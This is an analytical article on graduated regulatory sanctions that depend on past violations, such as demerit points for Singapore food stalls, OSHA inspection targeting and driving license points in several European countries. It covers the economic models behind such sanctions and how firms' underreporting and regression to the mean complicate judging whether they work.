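# How Graduated Sanctions with Memory Change the Behavior of Regulated Firms

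## What a sanction with memory is and how its effects can be measured

Many regulators punish a violation more heavily when the violator already has a record. In April 2019 the Singapore Food Agency closed a food stall on Upper Paya Lebar Road for two weeks. The agency's *Suspension of licence of food stall no. 1* (2019) lists three offenses within twelve months: the licensee had failed twice to keep a chiller clean and once to keep the premises clean. Each offense carried four demerit points, and the fines totaled S$900. The third offense was no worse than the first two, but it brought the total to 12 points, the level at which a licensee risks suspension, so it led to the closure, while the first had led only to a fine.

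A sanction with memory is a penalty whose size or kind depends on the violator's recorded past violations as well as the present one. Graduated sanctions are penalties that a regulator arranges in steps, from a warning up to closure or loss of a license. Drivers, trucking companies, mines and banks all face some version of them. Each regime relies on a record, the official list of past violations or incidents that determines later penalties. Officials usually cite the same record as evidence that the penalties work. Most of the difficulty in judging these regimes comes from this double use, because a firm that faces a heavier penalty for a bad record can either behave more safely or keep violations and incidents from being recorded.

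### Six features of every regime

Points systems for drivers are the most widespread example. *Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) found that these systems share a structure but differ in which offenses they count, how they score them, how they add up the points, where they set the limit and how long a disqualification lasts. The same features describe regimes for firms, with the addition of who writes the record, since a firm often writes its own while police write a driver's.

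The first feature is what the regime counts, such as offenses, accidents or injuries. This matters because a firm can avoid an offense by following the rule, while an injury is partly a matter of luck. The second is how the regime weights each entry. Singapore gives a dirty chiller four points and a pest infestation six, and the Australian state of New South Wales doubles the points for some driving offenses during holiday periods. The third is the look-back window, the period for which an entry still counts. The fourth is the threshold, the count or score at which a heavier sanction applies. The fifth is the consequence of crossing the threshold, and the sixth is who supplies the record.

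The table below describes three regimes in these terms. The Singapore column is based on the Singapore Food Agency's *Understanding the Points Demerit System (PDS)*, and the limits for drivers come from Mondaq's *How long does it take to get demerit points back*. The third regime belongs to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which from 1999 used employers' own injury figures to choose workplaces for inspection. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) describes the cutoffs for the 2004 list.

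| Feature | Singapore food stalls | New South Wales drivers | OSHA inspection list, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Food safety offenses | Traffic offenses | Injuries and illnesses that lead to days away, restricted duties or a job transfer |
| Weight | 0, 4 or 6 points | Points per offense | One per case, divided by hours worked |
| Look-back window | 12 months | 3 years | 1 calendar year |
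| Threshold | 12 points | 13 points (4 for learners) | 15 cases per 100 full-time workers |
| Consequence | Two-week closure, then longer | License suspension | Priority for inspection |
| Who supplies the record | Inspector | Police | The employer |

The OSHA list is a sanction with memory only in a loose sense, because an inspection is not itself a penalty. But inspections can lead to penalties, and Li and Singleton found that workplaces just over the cutoff were 15.4 percentage points more likely to receive one. The program is also a useful test case because several research teams have studied it with strong methods.

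### Three ways a recorded rate can fall

Suppose the 25 food stalls in a district commit 100 violations a year, and inspectors find and record 50 of them. The regulator then introduces a points system, and the next year inspectors record 30, a fall of 40 percent. The fall could have at least three explanations.

| | Violations | Detection probability | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the points system | 100 | 50% | 50 |
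| Stalls behave better | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Inspectors find less | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Regulator removes the five worst stalls | 60 | 50% | 30 |

In the second row, the prospect of a penalty has improved conduct, which is deterrence. In the third, conduct is as bad as before and only the detection probability, the chance that a violation comes to the regulator's notice, has changed. The fourth row assumes that five stalls had committed eight violations each and the other twenty had committed three each. Once the five lose their licenses, 60 violations remain, although no surviving stall has changed its conduct. This is incapacitation, harm avoided because the violator is suspended or closed. Diners benefit, but only while the closure lasts. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, so a short suspension prevents very few violations by itself, and any larger effect has to come from how the stall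 behaves afterwards.

The recorded count is the number of violations multiplied by the detection probability, so neither can be determined from the record alone, however much data it contains. The record can also make conduct look worse when it has improved. If better-trained inspectors under the new regime find 80 percent of 70 violations, the record rises from 50 to 56 in a year when violations fell by almost a third.

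Detection does fall in practice, for several reasons. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño cite worries that points systems encourage drivers to flee crashes, and that police enforce less because they trust the system to deter violations. Where firms supply the record, the usual problem is underreporting, which means leaving out, delaying or downgrading events that the rules require a firm to report. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018), the US labor department's internal auditor, cited estimates that employers fail to report half or more of severe injuries. OSHA officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that nearly 220,000 employers may not have filed their injury summaries in 2019. OSHA had cited 255 employers for that failure in a little under two years.

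Separating deterrence from incapacitation is a different problem, since both reduce violations. Levitt (1995), in *Why Do Increased Arrest Rates Appear to Reduce Crime*, did this by looking at how arrests for one crime affect another. Locking up a burglar who also steals cars reduces both offenses, whereas a higher risk of arrest for burglary alone, if it works by deterrence, should push some burglars toward car theft. Levitt concluded that deterrence mattered more than incapacitation, especially for property crime, and that errors in the crime figures did not explain the pattern. The same reasoning applies to firms. Closing a stall stops every kind of offense there, while a heavy point score for dirty chillers might just lead a stall to shift effort away from something that carries no points.

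### Outcomes that are hard to hide

When a record may be unreliable, the most direct solution is to look at events that are hard to leave out of it, such as deaths. Recorded workplace accidents fall in recessions, and one explanation is that people work less hard and so more safely. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) proposed another, that workers report fewer injuries when jobs are scarce because they believe reporting one makes them more likely to lose their jobs. Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, so fatal accidents should also fall if work really becomes safer, but stay flat if only reporting changes. Across 16 rich countries, only the non-fatal accident rate moved with unemployment. A later study of Austrian firms, *Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (2011), found that workers who had reported an accident were more likely to be fired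 afterwards.

The test assumes that fatal and non-fatal accidents share enough causes to rise and fall together, which is plausible for falls and machinery accidents but less so for back strain. Deaths are also so rare that an industry expecting four a year will often have two or six by chance, and a real reduction of a quarter would be hard to detect for years. Hospital admissions are a compromise because they are more common than deaths and the hospital, not the firm, records them. Firms' own records also tend to be more reliable for severe injuries. The appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a study of OSHA inspections, cites evidence that employers record amputations quite accurately and chronic conditions such as carpal tunnel syndrome much less so.

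The other way to check the record is to measure injuries independently. A researcher can compare a firm's injury log with insurance claims for the same workplace, or send an inspector who does not know what the firm reported. One comparison that Johnson and colleagues cite matched 2003 reports to OSHA against workers' compensation claims and found differences but no systematic undercount. OSHA's own audits also found little misreporting, but they compared the employer's survey answers with the employer's own log, so they would have missed any injury that was never logged. The inspector general's much higher estimate of underreporting concerns a separate duty, to notify OSHA of individual severe injuries, so both findings may well be right.

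### Comparison groups and cutoffs

Even a perfect outcome measure does not show what would have happened without the sanction. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño note that the effect of a points system is hard to separate from the effects of the extra policing and publicity that tend to come with it. Researchers need a comparison group, and the best one is chosen at random. When an OSHA office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software picked a random subset. Johnson and colleagues compared the workplaces the software had picked with those it had not, and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

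Even when workplaces are selected for inspection at random, the estimated effect on injuries can be biased if inspections change what employers record. An employer who has just been inspected might keep fuller logs, which would hide a real improvement, or might leave injuries out to avoid another visit, which would create a false one. Random recording errors are less of a concern because they make the estimate less precise without biasing it, as Levitt (1998) explains for crime figures. Johnson and colleagues could not observe changes in recording caused by inspections, so they tried to limit the bias by counting only injuries serious enough to cause days away from work and by rerunning the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad recordkeeping.

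Where nobody has randomized, a threshold can serve instead. A regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of a cutoff or date, which should otherwise be alike. A workplace with 15.1 injuries per 100 workers is hardly more dangerous than one with 14.9, but only the first goes on OSHA's priority list. Li and Singleton found that the chance of a planned inspection jumped by 22.7 percentage points at the cutoff. Since most workplaces above the line still escaped inspection, they divided the jump in later injuries by the jump in inspections:

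effect of an inspection = (change in injury rate at the cutoff) ÷ (change in inspection probability at the cutoff)

The estimated reduction was 1.6 cases per 100 workers, about 20 percent of the rate at the cutoff. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) studied the same program with both a randomized trial and a regression discontinuity and found no statistically significant effect. Li and Singleton got a similar null result when they used only data from 2007, the one year covered by the Department's discontinuity analysis. Inspections probably do reduce injuries modestly, but one year of data is too little to detect the effect. All of these estimates rely on injuries that employers reported.

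The method has two important weaknesses for studying sanctions with memory. First, if firms know the threshold and can influence their score, some will arrange to land just below it, so firms on the two sides are no longer alike. Food stalls, for example, always know that the threshold is 12 points. Second, the method can miss deterrence. A stall with eight points has the strongest reason to clean its chiller, because one more major offense could close it. Comparing it with a stall that has just been closed measures the effect of the closure but misses the effect of the threat, so a regime that works mainly by threat can look useless at its own cutoff.

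### Regression to the mean

Graduated sanctions are designed to fall on firms that have just had a bad year, and a bad year is partly bad luck. Firms selected after an unusually bad year therefore tend to look better the next year even without any intervention, which is called regression to the mean.

If 1,000 identical food stalls each pick up an average of one four-point offense a year, at random, about 80 of them will reach three or more offenses, and so 12 points, by chance. Those 80 will average 3.3 offenses that year and one the next, like all the others. A regulator who closed all 80 for two weeks would see their offenses drop by 70 percent and might well credit the closures, even though the drop would have happened without them.

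Real data show a similar but less tidy pattern. *Illustrating Regression to the Mean*, an appendix to a US road safety study, gives crash counts for stretches of road in successive three-year periods. In California, 92 stretches had three or more crashes in 1997–99, for a total of 350. In 2000–02 the same stretches had 193, a fall of 45 percent, while crashes across the whole set of roads rose by 14 percent. On stretches with exactly two crashes in the first period, crashes fell by 49 percent in California but only 19 percent in Utah, presumably because the dangerous roads in Utah were more consistently dangerous. Because the size of the effect varies from place to place, an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount, and again needs a comparison group of firms with equally bad records that were not sanctioned.

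### Why firms are harder to judge than drivers

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño stress that driving points go on the license of whoever was at the wheel, not the vehicle's owner. A firm has more ways to limit the effect of its points, partly because its record may attach to a single site or a legal entity. Lai (2026), in *Paul's Paragon outlet suspended over cockroach infestation*, reported that a Singapore branch of the French bakery chain Paul reached 12 points and closed from June 23 to July 6, 2026. Only that branch closed. Either kind of record also gives an owner a reason to reorganize under a new name, since the new entity may start with no points.

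The company said that cracks and crevices in the building could have harbored the pests. That may be true, and a firm can fix structural problems that an employee cannot. In other cases, the firm can blame a lapse on a careless employee, dismiss that person and change nothing else. The Paul branch closed for renovation from April 1 to June 6, before the suspension began. Comparing its hygiene before and after June 23 would therefore miss the effect of the repairs. Starting the comparison in April would include the repairs, but would not show whether the points, the first inspection or the company's concern for its reputation had prompted them.

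Firms can also contest a citation, and Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA often reduced a fine when the employer fixed the problem at once. An appeal can take an entry off the record, and under some rules a long enough appeal could outlast the look-back window. Singapore prevents this kind of delay from working by dating points to the offense rather than the conviction.

The largest difference is who controls the record. The regulator learns of an injury only if the worker tells the employer and the employer reports it. If workers disclose 80 percent of injuries and employers report 60 percent of those, the detection probability is 48 percent. Pressure against reporting at either stage lowers that probability, and the employer can apply it at both. Mine operators have a motive to do so because high injury rates can raise a mine's insurance costs and single it out for more enforcement,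 according to a federal audit of mine safety quoted in Claims Journal (2014), an insurance trade publication. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that using self-reported injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses others whose rates are low because their records are wrong.

According to Claims Journal (2025), OSHA now also selects workplaces for inspection if their injury rates are well below their industry's average or if they filed no summary. An employer who wants to avoid inspection would then do best to report a rate near the average, whatever its true rate.

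## Why regulators punish repeat violations more, and what the models predict

An employer who reports an average injury rate to avoid an inspection is comparing the cost of two courses of action. Economists have modeled choices like this since 1968, when Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* that offenders weigh the gain from an offense against the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. The economics paper *Certainty of Punishment* applies the same reasoning to regulated businesses. A firm complies when

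inspection probability × fine ≥ cost of complying

If complying costs 10 and inspectors catch a quarter of violations, a fine of 40 is just large enough to deter a violation. This rule does not depend on the firm's past, so it gives no reason to close the Singapore food stall for its third offense but not for its first.

### The puzzle of rising penalties

Economists who modeled penalties that depend on past offenses mostly failed to show that penalties should rise with repetition. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) considers four assumptions about what people gain from an offense. Under one of them it may be best to punish repeat offenders more severely, under another less severely, and under the other two the best penalty stays the same. In *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001), people can offend twice and have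 limited money, so a larger fine for the first offense leaves less to take for the second. The scheme that deters both offenses with the least detection effort takes everything the offender owns for the first offense and nothing for the second.

A small example shows why. Suppose each offense brings a gain of 10 and an offender can pay 40 in total.

| Fine for first offense | Fine for second offense | Lowest chance of being caught that deters |
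|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 33% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 100% |

Money reserved for a second fine can deter only people the police have already caught once, so it does little to discourage a first offense. (The top row needs 33 percent rather than 25 because someone who has already paid 40 can offend again for free.) Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, adds that authorities catch known offenders more easily, which is another reason for penalties to decline with repeat offenses.

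Yet rising penalties are widespread, and several explanations might apply to firms. One is that the law often limits the first fine. Müller and Schmitz, in *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted*, showed that a heavy second fine then helps deter first offenses, because a first-time offender also fears the fine for the next one. Miceli (2013), in *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, assumed that enforcers are uncertain how much offenders gain; a repeat offense presumably suggests a gain that the first fine was too small to outweigh. Mungan (2012) considered people who sometimes offend through a lapse of self-control. They may pass up a profitable offense today so that a later lapse does not count as their second. Dana suggested that punishment teaches people what is wrong, and Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*,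 formalized this idea. It seems to fit a new food stall, which may not know the rules, better than a mining company with a legal department.

### Harrington's model of good and bad records

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) presented the model that most influenced thinking about regulated firms. Harrington wanted to explain why American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, although inspectors seldom came and fines were small. In 1982, Landsberger and Meilijson had proposed penalties that depend on a taxpayer's record, but Harrington was the first to apply the idea to environmental rules, according to Stafford's *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008).

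The regulator sorts firms by their records into a good group, which it inspects rarely, and a bad group, which it inspects often. When inspectors catch a firm in the good group violating, the regulator moves it to the bad group. When they find a firm in the bad group complying, it has a chance to move back. Suppose complying costs 10 per period, the law caps fines at 40, and a cost one period from now counts for 90 percent of the same cost today.

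| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection chance per period | 5% | 20% |
| Inspector finds a violation | No fine, record becomes bad | Fine of 40, record stays bad |
| Inspector finds compliance | Record stays good | Record becomes good |
| Cheapest choice for the firm | Violate | Comply |
| Expected total future cost | 13.8 | 44.6 |

The last row comes from two equations. Let G be the expected total future cost of a firm that has a good record and B that of a firm with a bad one, if the firm violates in the good group and complies in the bad one:

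G = 0.9 × (0.95 G + 0.05 B)

B = 10 + 0.9 × (0.20 G + 0.80 B)

Solving them gives G = 13.8 and B = 44.6. No other plan is cheaper. Complying in every period would cost 100 in total, while violating in every period would cost 24.8 for a firm that starts with a good record and 80 for one that starts with a bad one.

A firm with a bad record therefore complies at a cost of 10, although the expected fine for violating is only 8 (20 percent of 40). Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, call this effect leverage. In this example, leverage keeps a firm with a bad record in compliance as long as complying costs less than about 17.9, more than twice the expected fine. Firms with higher costs never comply and pay the fines instead.

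A good record lasts 20 periods on average and a bad one lasts five, so in the long run the firm complies in a fifth of periods, and it never pays a fine. The regulator inspects an average of 8 percent of firms per period. If it spread those inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 3.2 and no firm would comply. Under Becker's rule, full compliance would require inspecting 25 percent of firms per period.

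This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. A regulator with no memory could pick a fifth of firms at random each period, tell them that they face a 25 percent chance of inspection, and get the same amount of compliance with an average inspection rate of only 5 percent. So concentrating inspections saves a good deal even if the regulator ignores records. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) combines random targeting with memory. The regulator moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random, never inspects the others, and lets a firm out only when an inspector finds it complying. With the numbers above, this takes an inspection chance of about 13 percent in the target group, or 2.6 percent on average. Memory affects only how a firm leaves the target group, so firms in the uninspected group have no reason to hide violations.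 But the scheme does not work where complying is too expensive or the regulator wants compliance most of the time.

Friesen also notes that sorting firms into groups brings no advantage if the aim is full compliance, because a firm that never violates faces no threat of being moved to the bad group. In Harrington's model, the firms with good records are the ones breaking the rules, so a clean record means only that no inspector has caught the firm recently.

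Other results depend on details that regulators may not control. Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the conclusions need not hold without those assumptions. Joseph Greenberg's 1984 version added a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm could leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this version could cut violations dramatically. They also note that if inspectors sometimes cite a compliant firm by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and has to be inspected every period. The risk of such mistakes is an argument for limited look-back windows.

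Explanations other than Harrington's also fit the facts. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others. Still, regulators do seem to take past violations into account in practice. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills by Eric Helland, who found that inspectors came more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. Economists have since estimated a model for US air pollution in which penalties depend on a firm's record.

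### Laboratory tests

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 Purdue University students, each of whom chose 61 times whether to comply. Players with a good record faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those with a bad record faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. They varied the cost of complying and the chance that a player with a bad record would regain a good one after an inspection showed compliance. After each round the game continued with 90 percent probability, which gave players about the same reason to care about the future as the discount factor in the example above.

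The table shows how often players with a bad record violated.

| Cost of complying | Predicted, 10% chance of return | Observed | Predicted, 90% chance of return | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 64% |

The middle row is the best test of leverage. Complying cost 200 and the expected fine was 150, so under Becker's rule everyone should have violated. Under Harrington's model, players should have complied if they had a good chance of clearing their record. Raising that chance from 10 to 90 percent cut violations from 49 to 37 percent, and from 47 to 29 percent in later rounds, when players had more experience. Both drops are far smaller than the predicted drop from 100 percent to zero. Players with a good record violated between 73 and 93 percent of the time where the model predicted that they always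 would.

Cason and Gangadharan could explain most of the gaps by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. A regulator who sets penalties so that a firm only just prefers to comply should therefore expect it to comply about half the time, even though this is the cheapest policy in theory. In the worked example, one period of violation with a bad record would raise the firm's expected cost only slightly, from 44.6 to 48.2.

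*The Good, the Bad and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004), an earlier experiment, compared Harrington's rule with Friesen's and with simple random audits. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's rule, players complied 12 percent of the time when they had a good record and 75 percent when they had a bad one. Cason and Gangadharan found similar rates, 11 and 63 percent, in their most comparable treatment.

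Players can also learn to work around enforcement that depends on past violations. In a tax experiment by James Alm and colleagues (1993), which Cason and Gangadharan describe, players caught cheating were certain to be audited in later periods, so they could cheat until caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. When the audits covered past periods instead, players complied more, since they could not change what they had already filed. Auditing past periods only works where the evidence survives, so it can work for tax records but not for last year's smoke emissions.

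None of this shows that penalties should rise from one offense to the next. Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues (2015) compared rising and falling fines in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* and found that falling fines did more to discourage risky behavior. They explain that someone who faces a low enough first penalty is better off committing the first offense and continuing until caught. Emons was one of the researchers, and the result supports the earlier theory. It probably applies best where a regulator can legally impose a large first fine. The law caps that fine for many environmental violations, so regulators cannot choose a falling schedule for them.

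All of these players were individuals, and most played for a few dollars. Cason and Gangadharan's players could not hide a violation from an inspector, so the experiment measured deterrence without the problem of underreporting.

### What an entry on the record costs

In the worked example, a violation on a clean record carries no fine, but once an inspector records it, the firm's expected future cost rises from 13.8 to 44.6. This increase of 30.8 begins one period later, so it is worth 27.7 today. The firm would therefore pay up to 27.7 to keep the violation off its record, almost three times the cost of complying.

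The same difference of 27.7 is why a firm with a bad record complies. If it violates for one period, it saves 10 but faces an expected fine of 8 and gives up a 20 percent chance of regaining its clean record, worth another 5.5. A regulator could weaken the temptation to hide violations by making a bad record less costly, but if the difference fell below 10, the firm would stop complying.

Suppose that firms with good records find a free way to hide half of the violations that inspectors would have caught. The chance that a violation reaches the record falls from 5 to 2.5 percent per period. Firms then spend less time in the bad group, where they comply, so they comply 11 percent of the time instead of 20. Yet recorded violations fall by 44 percent, so an official who looked only at the record would conclude that the policy was working better.

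### When a firm will report itself

Regulators can respond by rewarding firms that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to Becker's framework. If a violator faces a 20 percent chance of a fine of 40, the expected fine is 8, and a firm that cares only about expected cost will report if the penalty for reporting is no more than 8. Setting that penalty at 8 keeps deterrence the same, because violating still costs 8. The regulator no longer has to look for the firms that report, and those firms face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Arun Malik had also found in 1993 that self-reporting can save on monitoring.

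This reasoning leaves out the record. If an entry costs the firm the same whether it reports the violation or the regulator finds it, the firm will report only when

fine if reported + cost of the entry ≤ detection probability × (fine if detected + cost of the entry)

In the worked example, a firm with a clean record pays no fine either way, so reporting costs it 27.7 and keeping quiet costs 5 percent of that, or 1.4. Waiving the fine would achieve nothing, since there is none to waive. The regulator could give a reported violation much less weight on the record, at most a twentieth of a detected one in this case. Or it could punish concealment separately. With the cost of an entry fixed at 27.7, the penalty for hiding a violation would have to be at least as large as in this table:

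| Chance that the regulator finds a hidden violation | Penalty for hiding that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 526 |
| 20% | 111 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 80% | 7 |

If the law capped the penalty for hiding a violation at 40, like the other fines, the regulator would have to find about 41 percent of hidden violations. Finding them usually means checking the firm's reports against an independent source, which is a different job from inspecting its chillers.

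The EPA has made this trade since 1995 through its Audit Policy. As Stafford describes it, a firm that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though it still owes whatever it saved by not complying. Among disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which the EPA had data, 97 percent led to a full waiver of the punitive part. A facility loses the full waiver if the same or a closely related violation occurred there within the past three years, or within the past five years at another site with the same owner. This weakens the incentive to disclose for the firms whose records give them the most reason to hide a new violation.

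The EPA regulated about 1.1 million facilities in 2005 and inspected or evaluated some 21,000 of them, while about 1,500 disclosed violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose 2004 study Stafford cites, found that most disclosures in the early years concerned reporting and recordkeeping. Firms may have been disclosing the violations that were least damaging to admit.

Stafford extended Harrington's model to let firms report their violations, and to let the regulator treat them more leniently in future if they did. In the extended model, firms looked harder for accidental violations, such as a leaking tank, and disclosed and repaired more of them. But under reasonable conditions the leniency could also make firms less careful to avoid deliberate violations. Similarly, in earlier models by Robert Innes and Anthony Heyes, a lower penalty for reported harm brings more reports but may reduce the care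 a firm takes to prevent the harm. Innes also found that firms that report save the money they would have spent on avoiding detection.

In Livernois and McKenna's model (*Truth or Consequences?*, 1996), firms must report whether they meet a pollution standard, and the regulator can force violators to comply. Lower fines can then increase compliance, because heavy fines lead violators to lie. A firm that lies keeps polluting until an inspector visits, while one that admits the violation has to fix it sooner. If so, regulators who want honest reports should put most of the penalty on false reports.

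All of these models assume that the firm knows about its violations or can find out about them. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, asked whether liability might discourage a firm from looking. Suppose employees commit ten violations a year and the regulator finds one. An internal audit prevents two and documents the other eight, and the regulator now finds half of those. Violations fall from ten to eight, but the firm pays four penalties instead of one. A firm that expects this may decide not to audit. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that strict liability for employees' crimes will not lead firms to report themselves or cooperate, although prosecutors often need evidence from the firm to convict individuals.

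The problem may grow as penalties near the top of the scale. Hamdani and Klement studied professional firms after a criminal conviction helped destroy the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. They showed that the threat of going out of business can discourage, rather than encourage, monitoring within such firms, and that civil fines might deter misconduct better under some conditions.

### Escalation as persuasion

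Regulators often defend graduated sanctions on other grounds. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that an inspector should begin with persuasion and escalate only if the firm does not respond, first to warning letters, then to fines, criminal charges and finally loss of the license. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. They believed that many managers want to obey the law, and that an inspector who starts with a fine may make a cooperative firm resentful. The threat of harsher sanctions makes the early persuasion credible. The approach depends on the inspector meeting the same firm often enough to remember how it responded last time.

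A light first penalty also means a firm loses less by reporting a violation, as the reporting models recommend. But a warning still goes on the record, and its main harm to the firm is that it can lead to harsher penalties later. A firm that understands this has a reason to hide even a violation that would bring only a warning letter.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes graduated sanctions in communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In her account, the first fine was often tiny. It reminded the offender that others were watching, whereas a large fine on someone in unusual difficulty might only have caused resentment. Unlike most regulators, irrigators could often see for themselves when a neighbor took water out of turn, so the group did not need the offender to report it.

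## Driving license points and safety scores for trucking companies

Irrigators can watch one another, but nobody sees most traffic offenses, and drivers do not report their own speeding. A points system therefore records only the offenses that a police officer or a camera catches. About 44 countries had some form of points system by 2011, and several keep registers that let researchers follow millions of drivers for years.

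### Norway's schedule

Norway's system began on January 1, 2004. According to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Penalty points on your driving licence*, these offenses carry points:

| Offense | Points |
|---|---|
| Speeding by 11–15 km/h where the limit is 60 km/h or lower | 2 |
| Speeding by 16–20 km/h where the limit is 70 km/h or higher | 2 |
| Failing to secure a passenger under 15 | 2 |
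| Speeding by 16 km/h or more where the limit is 60 km/h or lower | 3 |
| Speeding by 21 km/h or more where the limit is 70 km/h or higher | 3 |
| Running a red light | 3 |
| Unlawful overtaking | 3 |
| Failing to give way | 3 |
| Driving through a hatched area | 3 |
| Driving too close to the vehicle in front | 3 |
| Driving a tuned-up motorcycle or moped | 3 |
| Using a mobile phone unlawfully | 3 |

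A driver receives a written warning at four points and loses the right to drive for six months after collecting eight within three years. Points from several offenses at one stop add up. An experienced driver reaches the eight-point limit after three or four separate offenses. Points count double during a new driver's two-year probation, so any two offenses are enough. Drivers cannot appeal the points themselves, but they can refuse the fine and go to court.

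Each entry expires three years after the driver accepts the fine or the court's decision becomes final. Drivers who have served a six-month suspension also start again without the points that led to it. Someone just back from a suspension is therefore further from the next one than a driver who has six points and has never lost a license. Returning is harder for new drivers, who must pay for a new provisional license and pass both the theory and practical tests again, as Larsen (2023) explains in *Improving Road Safety for Young Drivers*.

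Other places let drivers clear their records in different ways. Quebec revokes a license at 15 points and deletes each entry after two years. Italy gives every driver 20 points to lose and adds two for every two clean years, up to 30. Spain starts drivers at 12 and restores the full balance after two years without an offense, or three if the last offense was very serious. Spanish drivers can also recover up to six points by attending a 12-hour course, which cost €170 in 2006.

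### Before and after the start date

Italy's system took effect on July 1, 2003. De Paola, Scoppa and Falcone (2013), in *The deterrent effects of the penalty points system for driving offences*, used a regression discontinuity around that date and found about 9 percent fewer accidents and 30 percent fewer deaths. Bruzzone, Castriota and Tonin (2019), in *Points or Prison?*, used the same kind of design on every Italian accident with a death or injury from 1996 to 2016. Comparing the 300 days before and after the start, they found 2.3 fewer deaths a day, a fall of 12 percent. Italian road deaths were already falling, from 7,096 in 2001 to 3,283 in 2016, and results like these depend heavily on how researchers model such a trend. The 12 percent estimate is closer to what other studies have found, and deaths are hard to hide, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

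Spain introduced points three years later. Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas (2018), in *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety*, counted the drivers whom police recorded as breaking a rule in crashes outside towns, for each of 50 provinces on each day from July 2004 to June 2008. After the reform, the number recorded for offenses that carried points fell by 13.8 percent. It fell by 12 percent for offenses with a four-point penalty, 24 percent for six points and 29 percent for eight, as one would expect if the points themselves deterred drivers. Fines had not changed. Crashes caused by factors such as sudden illness or mechanical breakdown showed no clear change.

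Before adjustment, the number of offenders fell only 6 percent, from 57.5 to 54.0 per province per month. The rest of the estimated effect appears when Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues adjust for seasons, the economy and existing trends. The adjustment reduced the fall in deaths from a raw 26 percent to an estimated 16 percent.

These Spanish deaths are a weaker check on the record than they seem, because the researchers counted only deaths in crashes where police had noted an offense that carried points. If officers became reluctant to note such offenses once drivers could lose their licenses over them, the count would fall even if the roads were just as dangerous, and crashes with no such offense would rise. The estimates for those crashes were positive, between roughly 6 and 21 percent, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from changes in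 recording. The Italian studies avoid this problem by counting all road deaths.

Both countries also publicized their reforms. Spain's government advertised for six months and wrote to about 14 million drivers, so the estimates measure the combined effect of the points and the campaign. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues did show that the share of police assigned to traffic patrols stayed at around 7 percent. They also found that less than 1 percent of licenses were under suspension and that allowing for suspensions barely changed the results, so keeping suspended drivers off the road explains little of the effect.

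### Which offenses fell

Benedettini and Nicita (2011), in *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, found that seat belt offenses in Italy fell by 68 percent, while other offenses barely changed. Drivers lost five points for not wearing a belt, the same as for speeding by 10 to 40 km/h. Wearing a belt takes almost no effort, while driving slower makes a trip longer. A driver who wanted to keep a license and still drive fast could therefore buckle up and save the points for speeding.

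Benedettini and Nicita found that each 1 percent fall in seat belt offenses in Italy went with a 0.13 percent fall in deaths and injuries among people in cars and a 0.18 percent rise among people outside them, such as pedestrians. They think belted drivers drove more aggressively. Studies of seat belt laws have reached different conclusions about whether this happens, and Italy had raised the fine for not wearing a belt at the same time, so points were not the only reason for the change. Still, the study suggests a risk in how points are weighted. If two offenses carry the same number of points, people will give up the one they value less, which may not be the more dangerous one.

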